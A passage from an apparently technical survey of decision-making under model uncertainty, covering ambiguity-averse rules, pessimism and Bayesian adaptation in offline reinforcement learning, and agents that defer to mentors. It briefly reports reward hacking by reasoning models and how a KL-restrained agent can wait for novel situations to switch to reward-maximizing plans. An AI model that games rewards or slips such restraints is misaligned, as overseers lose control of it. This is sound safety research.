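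Σ μ(m) × φ( E_m[u(f)] ),

where φ is an increasing function. The probabilities μ represent the agent's uncertainty, and the shape of φ represents its attitude. If φ is a straight line, the agent is an ambiguity-neutral Bayesian. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as payoffs rise, models in which the act does badly count for more. Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin over a given set as the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

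A common choice is φ(x) = −exp(−x/ξ), where a smaller ξ means more aversion. With μ(M1) = 0.35, the agent chooses New if ξ is above about 144, Hedge if it is between 15 and 144, and Keep if it is below 15.

When an act's payoffs differ little between models, its score equals that of a sure payoff of roughly mean − variance/(2ξ). This resembles a common practice in offline learning, where engineers train several models and subtract a penalty for their disagreement. Unlike some of those penalties, the smooth rule never violates monotonicity, because φ is increasing.

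One objection is that the rule requires μ, a prior over models that the agent had no good basis for choosing. The penalty also depends on how the designer divides uncertainty into layers. Suppose the agent learns that a lottery chose between M1 and M2, with a known 35% chance of choosing M1. The agent now faces only risk, but the formula still applies the same penalty unless the designer merges M1 and M2 into a single model.

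### Pricing implausible models

The variational rule in Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replaces the sharp cut-off of a confidence set with a price:

V(f) = min over p of ( E_p[u(f)] + c(p) ).

Here p is a probability distribution, and c(p) is higher for distributions the agent takes less seriously. An implausible distribution affects the score only if it lowers the act's expected utility by more than c(p). Maxmin is the special case in which c(p) is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it.

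Cheng and colleagues' offline algorithm similarly lets an adversary propose pessimistic value functions but penalizes their errors on the data. The general rule's weakness is that the axioms allow a huge variety of penalty functions, so a designer has to find some other reason to pick one.

Hansen and Sargent (2001) observed that people who build economic models sometimes suspect that their models are wrong, and that the agents in those models might have the same suspicion. Their multiplier rule starts from a single reference distribution q and sets the price of p at λ × KL(p‖q). The minimum then has a simple form:

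V(f) = −λ ln E_q[ exp(−u(f)/λ) ].

The worst distribution multiplies q's probability of each state by exp(−u(f)/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This makes bad outcomes more probable, and a smaller λ makes the shift larger. With a reference of p = 0.35 and λ = 50, the agent evaluates New as though p were about 0.10 and Hedge as though it were about 0.25. Adding the penalties for these distributions gives New a score of 36.4 and Hedge a score of 42.4, so the agent chooses Hedge. When the states are models, this is the smooth rule with an exponential φ and ξ = λ, so the agent's choices change at the same parameter values, 144 and 15.

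Under the multiplier rule, distrust of a model is hard to distinguish from dislike of risk. If q describes a coin flip that pays 100 or 0, and λ is 50, the flip is worth only 28. An expected-utility maximizer with a more risk-averse utility function would give it the same value. Strzalecki gave axioms for the rule and showed how an observer can measure its parameters from choices. Bets with known odds help because the penalty for distrust does not apply to them.

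Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten, so a designer has to reset λ whenever the units of reward change. *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, a paper on robust Bayesian estimation, fixes a maximum KL divergence from a benchmark prior instead of a penalty weight, so the class of priors stays the same when payoffs change.

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) shows that replacing the KL divergence with a chi-squared measure makes the score the mean minus a variance penalty, variance/(2λ). This formula is valid only where a higher payoff never lowers the score. At λ = 19, it would give New a score of about 10, even though New's payoff is never below 20. The formula no longer matches the underlying minimum there, which is about 25.

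A KL penalty in language-model training looks similar, but it restrains the policy instead of putting a price on beliefs. The two are connected by a standard duality. Penalizing a policy by β × KL(π‖π_ref) gives the same score as letting an adversary subtract an error Δ from the reward of each response, at a price of

β ln E_ref[ exp(Δ/β) ].

In the earlier example, the reference model produces a response once in a million times and the new model produces it 10% of the time. With β = 0.05, the adversary does best by subtracting about 0.58 points from this response's reward. The reward model overrated the response by 10 points, so the penalty protects against a far smaller error than the one that occurred.

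An agent that plans step by step has fewer rules to choose from. Marinacci and colleagues prove that the agent's preferences must be variational if they are monotone, recursive and averse to uncertainty. Preferences are recursive, roughly, if the agent can value a plan from its immediate payoff and the value of what follows. Marinacci and colleagues also report a 2025 result by Savochkin and colleagues that recursive smooth preferences must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which the exponential φ provides.

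### When every model may be wrong

Maxmin treats the models in its set as candidates for the truth. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agent has a set Q of "structured" models, which have some scientific motivation, and suspects that all of them are only approximations. It also considers "unstructured" distributions, which have no motivation except that they lie near a structured model. The score is

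V(f) = min over p of ( E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) ),

where c(p, q) measures the distance between the distributions. With a KL price, the agent computes the multiplier score under each model in Q and takes the lowest. As λ grows without limit, the rule becomes maxmin over Q, which Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues interpret as aversion to ambiguity without any fear of misspecification.

Suppose that under every model in Q, one act yields a sure 40 and another yields 0 or 80 with equal probability. Maxmin scores both acts at 40. With λ = 50, the gamble scores only about 25.5, because a small error in its odds would change its expected payoff, while the sure 40 doesn't depend on any odds.

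The justification extends the argument from unanimous rankings. One act is objectively better than another if its multiplier score is higher under every model in Q, and the agent settles the remaining comparisons cautiously. But an agent that satisfies certainty independence, the axiom behind the Gilboa–Schmeidler theorem, must trust its models fully, so an agent that fears misspecification must let its caution depend on the size of the stakes.

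This partly answers the objection that a confidence set may not contain the truth. However, the penalty is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to something the structured model rules out, so the rule protects an agent against wrong probabilities but not against an outcome that none of its models allows.

The 2025 criterion combines fear of misspecification with extreme aversion to ambiguity, and later work separates them. *Misspecification Averse Preferences* (Maselli, 2025) uses one parameter for distrust of each model and another for the attitude to not knowing which model fits best. An agent can then average over its models like a Bayesian while distrusting all of them, as in a criterion that Giacomo Lanzani axiomatized in 2025. The prior then gives the probability that a model is the best available approximation, rather than the probability that it is true.

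Maselli applies the cautious criterion to a monopolist who must set a price without knowing how much buyers will pay. In an earlier analysis by Ball and Kattwinkel, a seller who was extremely averse to ambiguity but trusted the set of models could lose the entire profit guarantee after an arbitrarily small change to that set. Taking the worst case over a set therefore doesn't by itself protect an agent from small errors in the set. The guarantee is no longer fragile in this way if the seller has some concern about misspecification.

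### Robots with adjustable optimism

Few experiments compare these attitudes in artificial agents. Beard, Butts and Gu (2023), in *Feeling Optimistic?*, built a path planner that uses the α-maxmin rule. Their α is the weight on the best case, so α = 0 is the most cautious setting. The planner estimates the effects of actions from 500 simulator samples per step, then picks the action with the best weighted score.

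In a 50 × 50 grid where the robot had a 10% chance of failing to move, the cautious setting did best, and rewards fell roughly in proportion to optimism. The samples were reliable, so further exploration wasted time. In a sailing task with shifting winds, more optimistic settings did better. The planner almost never met the same situation twice, and cautious settings tended to follow the wind to avoid small penalties. Even moderately optimistic settings reached the goal consistently.

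A third task placed a small reward near the robot and a larger one beyond its ten-step planning horizon. Cautious planners stayed near the small reward, while sufficiently optimistic ones explored until they found the larger one. This result reflects the task's design, which happened to put something good beyond the horizon.

Beard and colleagues conclude that the right attitude depends on how informative the samples are. They also tested UCT, a standard planner that chooses by expected value. It roughly matched the best cautious planner in the grid and came close behind the best optimistic one in the sailing task, although they tuned its search separately for each. They left UCT out of the third task because its longer horizon would have let it find the large reward. All these planners could keep drawing new samples from a simulator, so the results provide little evidence about an agent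 that has only a fixed dataset.

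## Averaging over models instead of assuming the worst

An offline learner can also drop the worst case and maximize its average return over the models that fit the data, as an ambiguity-neutral Bayesian would. It starts with a prior over models, updates it on the dataset D to get a posterior P(m | D), and solves

max over π of Σ P(m | D) × J(π, m).

For a single choice, averaging over models is ordinary expected utility maximization. If the agent acts many times, its policy can also depend on what it has seen since deployment, so it can test an uncertain action and go back to a familiar one if the test fails.

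### A trial with a way back

Suppose the agent chooses among Keep, Hedge and New ten times, and that using Hedge or New once reveals which model is true.

| Plan | Total under M1 | Total under M2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every time | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Try Hedge once, then take the best act | 960 | 395 | 395 + 565p |
| Try New once, then take the best act | 1,000 | 380 | 380 + 620p |

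A Bayesian agent with p = 0.35 tries New, which has an expected total of 597. A maxmin agent whose credal set runs from 0.1 to 0.6 tries Hedge, whose lowest expected total is 451.5, so a pessimistic agent can still experiment. But if p could be anything from 0 to 1, the maxmin agent would stay with Keep, for the same reason that Wald's rule rejects any test that sacrifices reward.

Offline algorithms that use confidence sets take this last kind of worst case. Most also learn policies that depend only on the current state, so the agent can't use the result of an earlier trial. Replacing such an algorithm with a Bayesian one therefore changes both the attitude to ambiguity and the ability to adapt, and either change could explain a better score.

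### Adaptive policies before NEUBAY

The idea of an agent planning its own learning is older than offline reinforcement learning. In his 2002 thesis, Michael Duff studied Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes, in which the agent's beliefs about its environment are part of the state, so the value of an action includes the value of what the agent would learn from it.

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, applied averaging over models to learning from fixed datasets. They describe the learner's problem as a game in which each episode uses one model, drawn from the posterior and hidden from the agent. They prove that the best policy in this game generally depends on the agent's history, and that the best policy without memory can do far worse. The agent needs only its current state and the models' probabilities, updated on its observations,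 rather than the full history.

One of their examples is a driver whose data come mostly from main roads, with a few trips along a faster side street. A pessimistic policy stays on the main roads. An adaptive policy starts down the side street and turns back if it finds unexpected conditions. In another, an agent must leave a room with four doors, and a picture indicates which one is unlocked. A policy without memory or randomness that misreads the picture will push at the same locked door forever.

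Their algorithm, APE-V, trains several value functions and gives them equal weight at first. After each step it shifts weight towards those that predicted the outcome well, and the policy acts on the weighted average. In the door task, APE-V often succeeded even when only one of the value functions had classified the picture correctly. A policy that used lower confidence bounds did poorly in such cases, because a single wrong value function could pull the bound for the right door too low.

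In unfamiliar mazes, APE-V succeeded 79% of the time after training on 1,000 mazes, compared with 75% for a conservative version. With 200 training mazes, the figures were 31% and 23%. The gains on standard robot-control datasets were small. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the data rarely being consistent with several distinct hypotheses. On those datasets they also trained the value functions with a pessimistic method, so the results don't show that adaptation can replace pessimism.

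### Long rollouts in place of a penalty

Ni and colleagues removed the pessimism as well. Their algorithm, NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), learns a set of world models and treats them as a sample from the posterior. It then trains a policy with memory to maximize average return across them.

The first tests of the principle used the two-armed bandit whose dataset covers only the arm that pays out half the time, with 100 pulls per test. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent always chose the familiar arm. Without a penalty, it briefly tried the other arm and then settled on whichever seemed better. The unpenalized agent earned slightly less than the penalized one when the unseen arm was worse and much more when that arm was better.

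A simple rule shows why the trade is so favorable. Suppose an agent pulls the unseen arm ten times and keeps pulling it only if at least six of those pulls give a reward. The agent loses 5 of 50 expected rewards if the arm never gives one, but gains about 40 if the arm gives one 90% of the time.

Ni and colleagues also construct a bandit problem in which, with positive probability, the Bayesian policy beats the maxmin policy by a definite margin in the true environment. The proof assumes that the posterior gives the true model positive probability. It does not show that such problems are common.

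Moving from bandits to robots brings back the overestimation that pessimism was meant to prevent. NEUBAY's main remedy is to train on long imagined runs, or rollouts, inside its models. A rollout of H steps estimates an action's value as

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rᴴ + γᴴQ,

where the r terms are the model's predicted rewards and Q is the value network's estimate of everything that follows. The network's estimate is usually the more inflated part. If γ is 0.99, it has a weight of 95% after five steps but only 5% after 300.

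Most model-based methods stop rollouts after 1 to 20 steps because small prediction errors build up. NEUBAY trains 100 models, uses one throughout each rollout, and ends the rollout only when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It also rescales the signals inside each network, which keeps the predicted states from growing explosively. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When Ni and colleagues instead stopped rollouts at the 90th percentile of disagreement, scores fell almost to zero on 16 datasets and value estimates became far too high.

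NEUBAY is still somewhat cautious. It ends rollouts soon after the agent reaches a situation where the models' predictions diverge, so the agent gets little practice at long stretches of unfamiliar behavior. It also mixes real data into training, often in a large proportion, which the paper describes as a softened form of regularization.

### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with 17 conservative methods and four earlier Bayesian-inspired ones. The tasks came from the public collections D4RL and NeoRL, and had simulated robots walk, handle objects or navigate mazes. A score of 0 roughly matches a random policy and 100 an expert.

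| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY's average | Best rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY was behind the comparison method in all four groups, but it set new records on seven datasets. For Adroit and AntMaze, the comparison method is the best model-based one.

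| Dataset | Previous best | NEUBAY |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, random | 27.9 | 34.1 |
| Walker, medium | 95.5 | 106.4 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 109.9 | 110.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 113.2 | 114.8 |
| Pen, cloned | 74.1 | 91.3 |
| Hammer, cloned | 5.0 | 14.4 |

Only three of these gains were statistically significant. Some of the others are much smaller than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 19 points for Walker medium-replay.

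NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behavior and 5 of 7 with medium-quality behavior and moderate coverage, but only 3 of 15 with medium-quality behavior and narrow coverage. On one of those 15, Hopper medium, it scored 54.2, while the best conservative method scored 110.8. Adding an uncertainty penalty raised NEUBAY's score to 105.8, so pessimism clearly helped there. In AntMaze the same change made NEUBAY worse, and Ni and colleagues suspect that the environment is simply hard to model.

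Two further tests help separate the effects of neutrality from those of adaptation. A small penalty made almost no difference to the D4RL walking average, while the largest one lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. Removing the policy's memory lowered that average only to 75.8 and raised the NeoRL average from 64.7 to 66.8. NEUBAY's competitive scores on these walking tasks therefore owe little to testing actions and backing out. The scores do show that a learner can control overestimation without an explicit penalty, which weakens the technical case for pessimism.

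For each dataset, the researchers chose two of NEUBAY's settings by testing policies in the true environment, which a real offline learner can't do. This is common practice, and the rival methods benefited from it too. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to choose settings from the data alone, using rollouts from a Bayesian posterior to estimate a policy's value.

### Policies that will go on learning

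Ni, Jain and colleagues make a broader case for adaptability in their September 2026 position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if a policy will keep improving after deployment, offline training should produce a good starting point for learning rather than a finished product. Such a policy needs memory, a tendency to try uncertain actions, and the ability to correct itself when they fail. Conservative training can miss good actions, because a policy that almost never takes an action may never learn that the action is good. Later online training often reinforces what a policy already does, which can narrow its behavior further.

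The position paper accepts that some conservatism may still be necessary, especially when the stakes are high. It also concedes that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves through interaction, and proposes scoring policies over several episodes in a range of environments. Until researchers run such tests, much of the argument will rest on bandits and small constructed tasks.

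One experiment suggests that a conservative start can make later training less safe. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking in reasoning models, where a model exploits flaws in a learned reward. In all three conditions, more conservative offline training always led to more damage from reward hacking during online adaptation. This is a perfect rank correlation, which doesn't show how much the damage rose. They recommend calibrating conservatism instead of maximizing it.

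### How the number of trials changes the best rule

The value of a trial depends on how many chances the agent will have to use what it learns. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) analyzes this for a learner that starts with m logged samples from K arms and then makes T further pulls. Xiao and colleagues had proved that the optimistic UCB rule and the pessimistic LCB rule tie on worst-case regret when T = 1. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari therefore also measure how far each rule falls short of the policy that produced the logs.

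Suppose 9,991 of 10,000 samples come from one arm and nine other arms have one sample each. For a single pull, the bound on LCB's shortfall against the old policy is about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, while UCB's is about 1. UCB has the advantage in a long deployment because LCB may never try a good arm that has few samples. LCB's worst-case regret against the best arm therefore grows in proportion to T, while UCB's grows only as √(KT).

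Their algorithm, OTO, uses an exploration budget to switch between the two rules. At each step, it uses lower confidence bounds to calculate how far its optimistic pulls may have fallen below a safe benchmark. It makes another optimistic pull only if the pessimistic pulls it has made, plus those it could still make, would make up for the possible shortfall. Otherwise it follows LCB. A longer deployment leaves more time to make up a shortfall, so the algorithm can explore earlier.

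A parameter α sets how loose the budget is. At α = 0, OTO is the same as LCB. When T is known, OTO's regret bound against the best arm is UCB's plus a term that shrinks as α grows, and at α = 1 its guaranteed shortfall against the old policy is about twice LCB's. The designer can therefore choose a middle ground between pure optimism and pure pessimism, but must still decide how much short-term loss to accept.

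Experiments with simulated robots suggest that the right balance between optimism and pessimism also depends on whether the task has changed. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most pessimistic of four policies did best when the online task matched the data, while the most optimistic did best after the researchers changed the dynamics and rewards. The paper's method, HiP3, therefore keeps a pool of policies and chooses among them at each step online. It averaged 88.6 on unchanged tasks and 77.3 on changed ones. Of the main methods it was compared with, the strongest on average was an online learner trained from scratch, which averaged 71.9 and 59.4. However, HiP3 first has to run its policies on the new task to rank them, and its performance still drops early in online training.

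### Trials that can't be undone

Trying an action and retreating works only if the agent can recover from failure. In these experiments, a simulated robot that falls loses the rest of that episode's reward, and then the simulator starts a new episode. Sentenac and colleagues' budget similarly relies on later pulls making up for a bad one.

Suppose a third model, M3, also fits the records in the Keep, Hedge and New example. Under M3, any departure from Keep causes permanent damage worth −10,000. If M1's probability is still 35%, New beats Keep on average only when M3's probability is below about 1.9%. The records contain no departures from Keep, so they can't show whether M3's probability should be 1% or 5%. A Bayesian agent can take irreversible harm into account, but its decision then depends on a prior that the records don't test.

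A practical learner may not represent M3. NEUBAY's posterior consists of 100 networks fitted to the same data, and if none of them predicts the damage, the agent gives it zero probability. Observations after deployment can shift weight among these networks but can't add one that predicts the damage. Average return on benchmarks gives little information about this risk, or about environments that no model in the learner's class describes.

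An agent that gets only one attempt gains nothing from being able to adapt. In the running example, it would face the original choice between Keep, Hedge and New, and its attitude to ambiguity would determine which it chose.

Ni and colleagues therefore recommend NEUBAY for settings that permit adaptation after deployment, and suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a system starting from an offline policy must still meet the same safety requirements as any online controller once it begins collecting new data.

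## How pessimism can leave an agent unable to act

An agent that can't undo its mistakes has good reason to be cautious, but a cautious rule may fail to recommend anything. All the agent's options may have the same worst case. Its credal set may be so wide that evidence never narrows it. Or its rule may permit several options without choosing among them.

### When every option could end in disaster

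Under model M3, any action other than Keep causes damage worth −10,000. Suppose a fourth model, M4, also fits the records, and under M4 Keep causes the same damage, perhaps because a worn part is about to fail. Keep, Hedge and New then all have a lowest payoff of −10,000, so Wald's rule ranks them equally. If the agent can randomize, the rule selects roughly even odds between keeping the process and changing it, which raises the lowest expected payoff to about −5,000.

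A model that is irrelevant to the choice can also produce a tie. If the whole site will burn down under M5 whatever the agent does, every act scores −10,000 and randomizing doesn't help. M5 doesn't affect minimax regret or baseline-relative objectives, because all acts do equally badly under it. These objectives help less with M3 and M4, under which one act is far worse than another.

A credal set can break the tie by limiting how probable the disasters are. Suppose M3 and M4 together have a probability of at most 1%, and M1 has at least a tenth of the remaining probability. Keep, Hedge and New then score about −60, −63 and −72, so the agent chooses Keep. But if M4's probability could be as high as 1.2%, Keep's score would fall to about −80 and the agent would switch to Hedge. The choice now depends on the upper limits for two disasters that have never happened, which are probably the numbers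 the agent has the least evidence for.

In Savage's framework, doing nothing is an act like any other, with a payoff in every state. Designers often treat it as the safe fallback, but it is cautious only if its payoffs are acceptable. For example, a driverless car that stops when its sensors disagree is safe in a parking lot but not in the fast lane of a freeway.

Pessimism isn't always the cause of the difficulty. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. No learning rule can guarantee a good result here, and a Bayesian who gives the two possibilities equal probability is guessing too. The objection to pessimism is stronger when the agent's information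 favors one action but a far-fetched model cancels that advantage.

### When evidence never narrows the set

Some philosophers want credal sets to be wide when evidence is thin. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* gives the example of an urn that holds marbles of unknown colors. A principle that treats all possibilities alike gives drawing a black marble a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colors named in English. The philosopher James Joyce argues that an agent that chose any single number would be acting as if it had evidence it doesn't have. He thinks the agent's credal set should include every distribution compatible with its evidence.

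An agent with such a set may be unable to learn. Suppose it is about to flip a coin of unknown bias, and its set contains every Beta prior. A Beta prior with parameters a and b works like a record of a heads and b tails from earlier flips. After h heads in n real flips, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(a + h) / (a + b + n).

After 800 heads in 1,000 flips, the prior with a = b = 1 gives heads a probability of 0.80, while a prior with a = 1,000 and b = 999,000 gives about 0.002. Each prior in the set will approach the truth if the flips continue long enough, but after any finite number of flips the set still contains priors whose estimates have barely changed. The range therefore stays at 0 to 1. Walley discussed this effect, called belief inertia, in 1991, as did Joyce in 2010.

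The set of all possible priors is even worse, because some of them make an outcome less probable once it has been observed. In *Coherence, Learning and Invariance*, Bradley gives the example of a prior over two coin flips that assigns probability ε/2 to two heads, ε/2 to two tails, and (1 − ε)/2 to each mixed result. Heads and tails are equally likely on the first flip, but after one head the probability of another is only ε. Bradley comments that an agent can't expect to learn if it accommodates inductive sceptics.

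A maxmin agent ranks options by their lowest expected value across a set of priors. Under belief inertia, that lowest value barely changes however much data the agent collects. A slot-machine arm that has paid out 800 times in 1,000 still has a lowest expected value of almost 0, the same as an arm nobody has tried, so the agent ranks the two equally.

Walley's model for count data avoids this by limiting every prior to s imaginary flips. In terms of Beta priors, a + b = s, and the range after h heads in n flips is

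h / (n + s) to (h + s) / (n + s).

With s = 2, the range starts at 0 to 1, then narrows to 0.67 to 0.83 after 8 heads in 10 flips and to 0.78 to 0.80 after 80 heads in 100. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, likewise argues that belief inertia is not a problem for a large class of credal sets. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes solving belief inertia by constraining the set as a whole.

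The designer still has to choose s, and the evidence about the coin doesn't determine it. Joyce accepts that an agent may learn nothing in cases like the coin. Vallinder replies that the same reasoning would make nearly all of an agent's beliefs inert, since an agent with no evidence can rule out almost no priors. The way to avoid this is to admit that the initial set is partly a subjective choice. This seems right, but it weakens the case against a Bayesian who subjectively chooses a single prior.

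Confidence sets avoid this problem where there are data because they drop models that fit badly, whereas prior-by-prior updating keeps every prior that gave the evidence nonzero probability. By Hoeffding's inequality at an error level of 5%, 800 payouts in 1,000 pulls limit the arm's true rate to between about 0.76 and 0.84. An untried arm keeps its full range, and a pessimistic agent may never try it, even when it would lose little by doing so. The agent then stays ignorant partly because of its own choices, which is one reason some theorists combine pessimism within each hypothesis with optimism across hypotheses.

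### When too many options are permitted

Maxmin ranks every pair of acts, but rules that use a credal set without taking a minimum often leave the agent with options it can't compare. Bewley's unanimity rule, for example, can't rank any two of Keep, Hedge and New.

Bewley proposed in 1986 that the agent should stay with the status quo until some alternative is better under every distribution. Here, the agent would stay with whichever option people have been using, Keep or New. This makes it conservative but not pessimistic, since it never ranks options by their worst cases. It would still switch from Keep to New if an observation made New better under every distribution.

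Without a status quo, the agent needs a rule for which options are permissible. Walley's maximality permits an option if no single alternative is better under every distribution. The philosopher Isaac Levi's E-admissibility is stricter and permits an option only if it is best under at least one distribution. Both rules permit Keep, Hedge and New, because each is best for some p between 0.1 and 0.6.

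The two rules give different results if Hedge yields 50 under M1 instead of 60. Its expected value is then 35 + 15p, which is higher than Keep's when p is above 1/3 and higher than New's when p is below about 0.23. Neither alternative beats Hedge at every p, so Hedge is maximal. But it is never the best of the three, so it isn't E-admissible. The difference disappears if the agent can randomize, because choosing New 20% of the time and Keep otherwise yields an average of 52 under M1 and 36 under M2, which beats this version of Hedge under both models.

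Neither rule determines which permissible option the agent should take. Levi addressed this by applying further criteria to the E-admissible options, including which has the best worst case, so pessimism only breaks ties.

Having no preference can be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* points out that an agent with precise probabilities must find at least one side of any bet acceptable, because if one side has an expected value of e, the other has −e. An agent that knows nothing about a coin may prefer to refuse both sides of a bet on it. But many decisions don't allow refusal. *Should you go with your best guess?* raises the possibility that people's estimates of the net long-term effects of their actions should be so imprecise that they are clueless about those effects, and they still have to act.

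### Removing improbable models

The simplest way to fix a flat worst case is to remove models that are too improbable, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does. But this can make a pessimist reckless. Suppose the agent gives M1 a probability of 93%, M2 6% and M3 1%. With β = 0.9, it considers only M1 and chooses New. By its own probabilities, New has an expected value of about −6 and Keep is worth 40, so an ambiguity-neutral Bayesian would choose Keep.

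Measuring acts against a baseline removes models like M5, but the agent may then end up just following the baseline. An agent that can ask for help has another option when it can't choose an act by comparing its own worst cases.

### Cohen and Hutter's agent

The most complete attempt at a pessimistic agent that still acts is the one that Cohen and Hutter define. The agent has a countable list of possible world-models and another of possible mentor policies, and gives every item some prior probability. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its expected discounted reward, rescaled to the same range. At each step, the agent does the following:

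1. Update the probabilities of all world-models and mentor-models on the history so far.
2. Add world-models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β.
3. Find the policy with the highest worst-case value over this set. Call that value Y.
4. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their current probabilities. Call the value of following that mentor-model in that world X.
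5. Draw a positive random number Z. If X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, let the mentor choose the action. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 3.

The agent is therefore more likely to ask when the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan. If Z is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2, X is 0.8 and Y is 0.5, the agent asks with probability 15%. Because Z is drawn at random, the agent keeps asking occasionally for as long as the mentor might know something valuable.

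The zero condition, Y = 0, covers the case where every policy has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then has no basis for choosing and hands the decision over. Cohen and Hutter assume that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive number, although the agent considers a reward of 0 possible. They prove that, under this assumption, the zero condition holds only finitely many times.

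They prove two results about performance. With probability 1, the value of the agent's pessimistic policy eventually comes at least arbitrarily close to the mentor's:

lim inf ( V(pessimistic policy) − V(mentor) ) ≥ 0.

Also with probability 1, the chance that the agent asks the mentor falls towards 0.

The proof works by contradiction. World-models whose predictions keep failing lose probability, so those left in the agent's set come to correctly predict the results of whatever the agent regularly does. If the mentor's policy still looked clearly better, the agent would keep asking the mentor and would learn to predict the results of the mentor's policy too. The worst-case value of the mentor's policy would then be close to its true value. Since the agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, its own policy must be about as good as the mentor's.

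The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 1/2. In the long run, the agent picks the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter suggest informally that a 99% pessimist would exploit any pattern that the evidence makes at least 99% certain, and that people overlook many such patterns.

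### Why the agent respects precedent

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause E, although the mentor might. The designers don't need to define E or even think of it.

The proof uses a made-up world-model, μ_E, which is identical to the true model μ until E happens, after which the reward is 0 forever. Because the two models make the same predictions until E happens, no evidence before then can change their relative probability. If the probability of μ_E is above 1 − β, the agent must include it, because the probabilities of the other models can't add up to more than β. Any plan that causes E at the next step then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent prefers a plan with a positive worst-case value, or asks the mentor if there is none.

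The remaining danger is that misleading evidence makes μ, and μ_E with it, look very improbable. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. It follows that the probability of respecting the precedent for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E. If this is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would help, because the evidence would raise the probability of μ and μ_E before the agent took over.

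The theorem applies equally to good and bad events, so a β high enough to rule out a new kind of accident also makes the agent unlikely to be the first to bring about an equally simple new benefit. For any fixed β, events that take longer to describe are less protected, since the matching μ_E will normally have a lower prior probability. The agent may therefore still cause some new events, but the designer can't choose which ones.

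The assumptions are also demanding. Nobody can compute the agent's probabilities except for very simple classes of models. The list must contain the true world-model and the mentor's policy. For the safety theorem, it must also contain μ_E, so checking whether E has happened can't be too hard a computation. The mentor has to be safe, because the theorem places no limit on what the mentor does when asked. The performance results hold only in the long run, with no bound on how long that is.

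Plaut and colleagues also criticize the performance guarantee for comparing the agent and the mentor from whatever situation the agent has reached. An agent that has already entered Hell meets the guarantee, because every policy earns the same reward there. Only the safety theorem can therefore protect against ruin.

### Imitation that leaves room for a question

Pessimism can also improve an imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines restraining a reward-seeking agent with a KL penalty for departing from a model of human behavior. If that model is a Bayesian average over possible humans, it must give some probability to simple behavior in new situations, even behavior that no real human would choose. The agent can wait for something unprecedented and then switch to a reward-maximizing plan with only a small increase in KL divergence.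 The paper proves a limit on this increase that doesn't depend on how much human data the imitator has seen.

The proposed alternative is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the human assigns, and asks for help the rest of the time. If one model assigns 30% and 70% to two actions and another assigns 50% to each, the imitator takes them with probabilities of 30% and 50% and asks 20% of the time. It never takes an action to which a plausible model assigns zero probability. This imitator is also intractable, and Cohen and colleagues say they lack the tools to test it.

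### Asking before an irreversible mistake

More recent guarantees don't use a worst case over models. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs. It never sees the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor.

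Their first theorem shows that if an agent asks the mentor for help in a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case its probability of causing a catastrophe approaches 1, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another, so the agent has to guess wherever it hasn't asked. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a wrong guess carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. An agent that guessed throughout a million steps would have about a four-in-a-million chance of avoiding catastrophe.

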